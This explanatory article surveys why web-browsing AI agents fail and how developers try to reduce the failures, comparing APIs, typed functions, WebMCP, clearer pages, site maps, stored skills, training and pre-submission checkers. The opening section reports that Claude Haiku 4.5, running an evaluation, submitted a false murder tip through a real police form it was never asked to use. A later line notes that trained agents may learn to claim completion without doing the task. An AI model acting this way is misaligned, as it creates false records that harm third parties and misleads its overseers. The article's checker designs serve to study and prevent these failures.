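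On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted false information through a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report, Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of those pages contained the police form, and Claude filled it in, indicating that it might have information about one of the killings.

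The submission created a record about a real victim in someone else's system. If the model had only misread the page, the mistake would have stayed in Anthropic's records, where staff could have corrected or deleted it. Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. They then found that the site's filter had marked it as spam, so it had never reached investigators. A more convincing tip might have taken up detectives' time.

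Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and reports that the cases found had minimal real-world impact. The company also disclosed that Claude had submitted forms on an unnamed government site when it should have stopped before the last step, and said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely.

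Better clicking would not have prevented the police form failure, because Claude operated the page correctly. The failure also makes *ClawBench*'s results harder to interpret. Training an agent to submit forms more readily would probably raise its score there, since the user has authorised every submission, but it could also make the agent more likely to submit a form that nobody asked it to send.

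## Ways to reduce the failures

Developers have tried to reduce these failures by bypassing the page, giving the agent higher-level actions, changing the page, or improving the agent.

| Approach | How it works | Measured gain | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass the page | API calls and code replace clicks | With recent models, similar success for less money | Access to an API | Many sites have no suitable API |
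| Raise the level of the actions | One function replaces a series of clicks | Few controlled results | Writing and maintaining each function | The functions may not cover the task |
| Change the page | Clearer labels and data make it easier to use | Large in one small test | Work by each site's owner | It is unclear which changes help |
| Improve the agent | Training, site maps, skills or checkers | From none to large | Practice sites, exploration or extra model calls | Gains may not carry over to new sites |

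### Calling an API or running code

In the 2024 experiment with GPT-4o, an agent using APIs completed about twice as many WebArena tasks as one using a browser. With newer models, most of that advantage has disappeared, but APIs are still cheaper. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, a system for managing a company's orders and accounts. One agent operated the pages through Playwright, and the other wrote terminal commands that called each platform's API.

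| Model | Browser | Browser cost per task | Terminal | Terminal cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | $3.29 | 72.7% | $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% | $3.97 | 78.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | $0.43 | 73.5% | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | $0.69 | 77.5% | $0.09 |

Only Gemini was clearly more successful with the terminal. The office tests by Artificial Analysis gave a similar result, and using code cost about a third as much as using the browser. Bechard and colleagues work at ServiceNow. Most of their tasks need only a few API calls on one platform, so the results could differ for longer tasks.

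The two agents had similar averages but different strengths. With Sonnet, the terminal agent solved 55 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. The terminal agent could filter a list easily by writing the filter into a web address. But it failed every task that required an administrator to act as another user, which the browser agent could do in two clicks. The API returned a success code, but nothing changed, because the setting depended on the browser's cookies.

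An agent that always chose the better method for each task would have solved 89.1% of the ServiceNow tasks. When Bechard and colleagues gave Sonnet both methods, it scored 72.1%, no better than with either alone, and used the browser for 82% of its actions. Opus scored 83.0% with both.

The measured gains from adding APIs also depend on how good the browsing agent is. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that adding human-written APIs to a browsing agent helped all five models they tested on WebArena, and raised GPT-5's success rate from 36.5% to 49.9%. But GPT-5 scored 52.9% on largely the same tasks in a different browsing harness without APIs. The agent also used more tokens and steps with the APIs, partly because it had to search an average of 437 functions per site.

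The main objection to this approach is that many sites don't offer the API an agent would need. Jiang and colleagues' position paper on web agents gives the example of cancelling a subscription, which may require signing in, declining several offers to stay, and confirming on the page. Sites that do have an API may require a key or limit the number of requests. The approach therefore suits business software, where the company using the agent controls access, better than it suits a railway's public site.

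Shortcuts also change what a browsing test measures. An agent that counts a user's commits through GitLab's API has done what the user wanted, but it hasn't shown that it can operate GitLab's pages. The same applies to the code that helped Browser Use reach 97% on Online-Mind2Web, and to the way an early version of WebFovea jumped directly to web addresses. These scores reflect the whole system, but they can't be compared directly with scores from clicking and typing.

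### Web$hell: one format for reading and acting

A mixed interface keeps the browser, but the model doesn't have to work with the raw page. *WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that converts each page into text records, using fixed rules based on the HTML. Each record has an address, a value and links to related records. On the ticket page, the passenger box would become an action record with an address such as A0003, the choices 1 and 2 as its value, and a link to the label "Passengers". The agent can search the records for a word, read only the matching ones, and carry out an action by giving its address. After each action, the program reports what changed and keeps the earlier version of the page so the agent can still read it.

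In one task, an agent had to find an old article in a news archive. A comparison system that combined web search, a browser and stored files presented the archive's search form as an unlabelled box and button. The agent using that system pressed "load more" until it ran out of turns. Web$hell presented the form as a single labelled action, which the agent used to find the article.

Using GPT-5.6 Luna, Web$hell completed 67.9% of 789 tasks from WebArena-Verified, a version of WebArena with more reliable scoring. The comparison system completed 57.8%. Navigation tasks cost about the same on average, at $0.022 and $0.024. However, Kim and colleagues had also tested a simpler combination, without the stored files, on a random sample of 100 of these tasks. It scored 74.0%, but they left it out of the full comparison. Web$hell may therefore lead the best alternative by less than ten points, or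 not at all.

A separate test supports the central idea. Without the links between text and related actions, the agent completed fewer tasks and cost more on two navigation benchmarks.

### One call instead of a dozen actions

Finding the cheapest train to Newbury for two people on 14 March might take these steps, if the calendar opens on January:

1. Click the station field.
2. Type "Newb".
3. Click "Newbury" in the suggestions.
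4. Set the passengers to 2.
5. Click the date field.
6. Press "next month".
7. Press "next month" again.
8. Click 14.
9. Press Search.
10. Wait for the trains to load.
11. Scroll the list and note the fares.
12. Scroll again and note the remaining fares.

With a typed action, the agent would make one call:

```
search_trains(to="Newbury", passengers=2, date="2027-03-14")
```

It would receive the trains as data:

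```
[{"departs": "08:05", "fare": 38},
 {"departs": "08:35", "fare": 41},
 ...
 {"departs": "10:35", "fare": 12}]
```

"Typed" means the function specifies what kind of value each input takes, so it can reject a date in the wrong format before the search begins. The agent no longer has to operate the suggestion list or the calendar, and a short program can pick the lowest fare. But if the agent enters 15 March by mistake, the function will accept the date and return trains for the wrong day.

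Jiang and colleagues proposed such functions in 2026 under the name "web verbs". A verb can call a site's API or run a browser script. Their Google Maps verb, for example, runs a script that takes two places and returns the travel time, distance and route. The script can still break when Google changes the page, but one developer can then repair it for every agent that uses the verb.

In the clearest example, a user planning a trip to Anchorage wants hotels ranked by their total distance to all the museums on the itinerary. The agent using verbs wrote a loop that added up the distances from each hotel to every museum. An agent using a browser instead put the museums into one route and used the length of that route. Even if every click worked, this would rank the hotels by a different measure from the one the user requested.

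The researchers wrote verbs for more than ten sites and report that their agent completed every task they tried, more than 100 in total. They describe comparisons with a browser agent for only two of those tasks, so the results don't show how much verbs improve success in general.

One counterargument is that stronger models will make clicking reliable enough, and the office tests support this for familiar applications. Jiang and colleagues reply that long sequences of clicks still give a model more chances to lose track of a requirement, which is the kind of error the strongest models made in *OSWorld 2.0*.

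Missing functions are a more serious problem. Bechard and colleagues also tested agents that could use only ready-made tools for each platform. These agents completed between 33% and 39% of the tasks, about half as many as the browser agents. One agent, asked to order an iPad Pro, found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket. Sonnet completed only 11.5% of the tasks on ServiceNow, where it had 83 tools, most of them narrow, but 55.6% on ERPNext, where it had seven general-purpose tools. Replacing the narrow tools with a single function that could make any API call recovered nearly all of the lost success.

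### WebMCP and its status

The WebMCP proposal would have site owners provide such functions themselves. Its name comes from the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. As Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) explains, a page can register an existing JavaScript function as a tool, or turn an HTML form into one by adding a few attributes. The browser then offers the tool to the agent and runs it on the page.

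The tool runs on the open page, so it can use the account the user is signed in to, which a separate API often can't. The agent still has to get to the right page, since each page registers its own tools. If the railway provided a tool for searching but none for choosing seats, the agent would have to click through the seat plan as before.

WebMCP is still experimental. In May 2026, Google announced a public trial that lets developers use it on live sites, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last* (2026). Nabors (2026) reports in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supported it by September. Nabors adds that WebMCP is a draft from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, and is not on the path to becoming a W3C standard. Its designers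 had already removed or replaced several functions that year.

Some companies are adopting WebMCP before its design is settled. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were adding it to live products. Microsoft's documentation from December offers WebMCP for testing in Edge 159 and advises sites to keep their normal controls.

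There is little evidence of WebMCP's effect on success rates. In a demonstration on Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* page, one agent has to examine more than 40 DOM nodes to book an appointment, while another has three tools, but this is an illustration rather than an experiment. *Intent to Experiment*, the notice for Chrome's trial, includes plans to measure how often agents use the tools and how quickly they respond, but neither figure would show whether agents complete more tasks.

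Adoption of WebMCP is also uncertain. A site that blocks agents has little reason to write tools for them, so WebMCP may spread first among sites that were already easy to automate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that outside developers could write functions for other companies' sites, as they do with browser extensions. That would cover more sites, but a site's owner could break those functions by redesigning the page.

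### Making pages easier to operate

Site owners can also help agents by improving the ordinary page. On the ticket site, they could make Search a real button instead of a styled `div`, and give each "Select" button a distinct name, such as "Select the 10:35 train, £12". They could also add a short status message:

```html
<div role="status">12 trains found</div>
```

The agent would learn from the message that the search had finished and that the list had more trains than the three it could see. Most of these changes would also help people who use screen readers.

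In the experiment by Elnaffar and Rashidi, the improved shop raised full success by 40 points and cut the average number of steps from 9.3 to 6.5. However, most of the gain came from tasks that depended on reading:

| Main difficulty of the task | Ordinary shop | Improved shop |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting all the product details | 23.3% | 100% |
| Comparing products | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Checking stock and using the basket | 73.3% | 96.7% |
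| Choosing a product under several conditions | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| Finding a store policy | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The improved shop's extra product data probably explains much of the gain in the first two rows. The evidence that clearer pages make agents better at operating controls comes mainly from the third row. Each task had 30 runs on each version, ten with each of three models, at the setting that makes replies least random. The results are therefore less certain than they would be from 30 independent runs.

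Elnaffar and Rashidi changed several features at once without testing them separately, and they do not list status messages among the changes. All three models they tested were older. Newer agents that use screenshots may gain less from better page code, since damaging the code in StressWeb lowered scores only slightly when agents could also see the page.

Some proposals have not yet been tested experimentally. For example, Jiang and colleagues suggest a new HTML attribute called `stable-public-locator`, which would give a control a permanent name. Developers would promise to keep the name when they redesigned the page, so scripts relying on it would keep working. The idea addresses a real cause of breakage, but it depends on developers keeping that promise for the benefit of outside software.

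### Giving the agent a map of the site

An agent on an unfamiliar site spends many of its steps looking for the right page. *WebNavigator* (2026) describes a system that explores the site beforehand:

1. A program without a language model starts at the home page and clicks its links, buttons and menus. It saves a screenshot of each new page and records which click led there. On later pages, it clicks only elements that weren't on the page before.
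2. During a task, the agent describes the page it needs, such as "page to edit product information".
3. The system compares this description with the saved screenshots and selects the 30 closest matches.
4. A model that can read images picks one of them, or none.
5. The system finds the shortest recorded route to that page and carries out the clicks itself.

With GPT-4o as the main model, WebNavigator completed 49.9% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 42.9% for AgentOccam with the same model. The gain was larger on the 48 tasks that involve more than one site, where WebNavigator scored 50.0% and AgentOccam 25.0%. The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because WebNavigator used a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to choose among screenshots.

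In the paper's headline result, WebNavigator completed 72.9% of the same 48 tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while IBM's agent CUGA completed 35.4%. The main model could account for much of that gap, since switching it from GPT-4o to Gemini raised WebNavigator's score by 23 points.

Gemini's score on these tasks fell from 72.9% to 54.2% when the system went straight to the closest match instead of choosing among the matches.

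A map is cheap to make. The largest one, for GitLab, took over five hours to build but cost only about $0.90 in computing, and every later task could use it. The program has to check the map regularly as the site changes. Exploring a live site is riskier than exploring a copy, because the program clicks buttons without knowing what they do. Developers can give it a list of controls to avoid, but if the list is incomplete, the program could accidentally reserve a seat on a real railway site.

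Agents with better navigation can still make mistakes after they reach the right page. In 58.7% of WebNavigator's remaining failures with Gemini, the agent reached the right page but then made a mistake, such as missing a condition or giving the wrong answer. Only 12.4% came from choosing the wrong page or finding no match.

### Saving what worked

Agents can also learn from their own attempts by storing procedures, often called skills. Bechard and colleagues let their terminal agent keep notes as it worked through each platform's tasks. On ServiceNow, the average cost per task fell by 43.7%, from $0.78 to $0.44, and the success rate rose by 3.4 points. Most of the notes described pitfalls, such as a field whose name in the API differed from its label on the page. The model already had good knowledge of GitLab, where the success rate rose by only 1.6 points and the cost increased slightly.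 The agent attempted each set of tasks only once, in a fixed order, so the gains depend partly on which tasks came first.

A stored procedure can also be a program that repeats a series of clicks. Lou and colleagues found that programs written by a language model mainly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them. With programs written by GPT-5-mini, the smaller GPT-5-nano improved from 24.4% to 28.6% on WebArena, while GPT-5 fell from 52.9% to 50.9%. Agents left many of the more elaborate programs unused.

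When the researchers turned one set of programs into plain-language guides, GPT-5, the strongest model, did better than it had with the programs or with no help, but GPT-5-nano did not. *WebXSkill* (2026) includes a mode in which the agent reads a guide and performs every step itself. If the order of suggestions in a station field changes, a program that always clicks the second one will pick the wrong station, while a model following the instruction "choose the exact station name" can adjust.

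### Training by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts many tasks in a browser, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. This requires a reliable score and sites that researchers can reset, because practising on a live site could mean buying thousands of real train tickets.

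Srivastava and colleagues trained a model on artificial pages, which made it better at handling forms and dates. Training with rewards made VeriGUI better at recovering from failed actions. But gains on small skills don't always carry over to whole tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a model on single skills, and it barely improved on full tasks until they added a planner.

Developers can also use a better general model or harness instead of additional training. *WebNavigator* reports a WebArena score of 45.7% for Plan-and-Act, a system based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with additional training. AgentOccam had scored 43.1% with GPT-4 Turbo and no extra training. The base models differ, so the small gap doesn't isolate the effect of training.

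The greater risk is that a model learns to score well without doing what the user asked, as the ICML workshop study of false completion illustrated.

### Checking before the last click

Rollback and tree search can repair many mistakes, but they can't undo a completed purchase. A separate checker could compare the order with the user's request before the agent presses "Buy". On the ticket site, it would confirm the destination, date, number of passengers and fare, and look for extras such as insurance.

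A checker's value depends on how often it approves wrong actions and how often it blocks right ones. Suppose an agent prepares 100 orders, of which 80 are right, and the checker approves 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The checker reduces the number of wrong orders placed from 20 to 6, but it also holds back 8 right ones. That would be worthwhile if the agent can ask the user about the orders held back.

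Published results don't include these rates for orders that haven't been submitted yet. Dong and colleagues tested judges on attempts that had already ended. The most accurate judge relied partly on the requests the browser had sent, but a checker that runs before submission wouldn't yet have the most important request, the one that places the order. The judges that Lù and colleagues tested were also poor at noticing side effects, which matter most when an order may contain something extra.

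A harness could hold the agent's final request, such as one that places an order, as *ClawBench* does, and release it only after a checker has compared its contents with the user's instructions. In *ClawBench*, a person had to identify the final request for each task in advance. An agent on an unfamiliar site would have to recognise that request without help, and if it failed, the request would go through unchecked.
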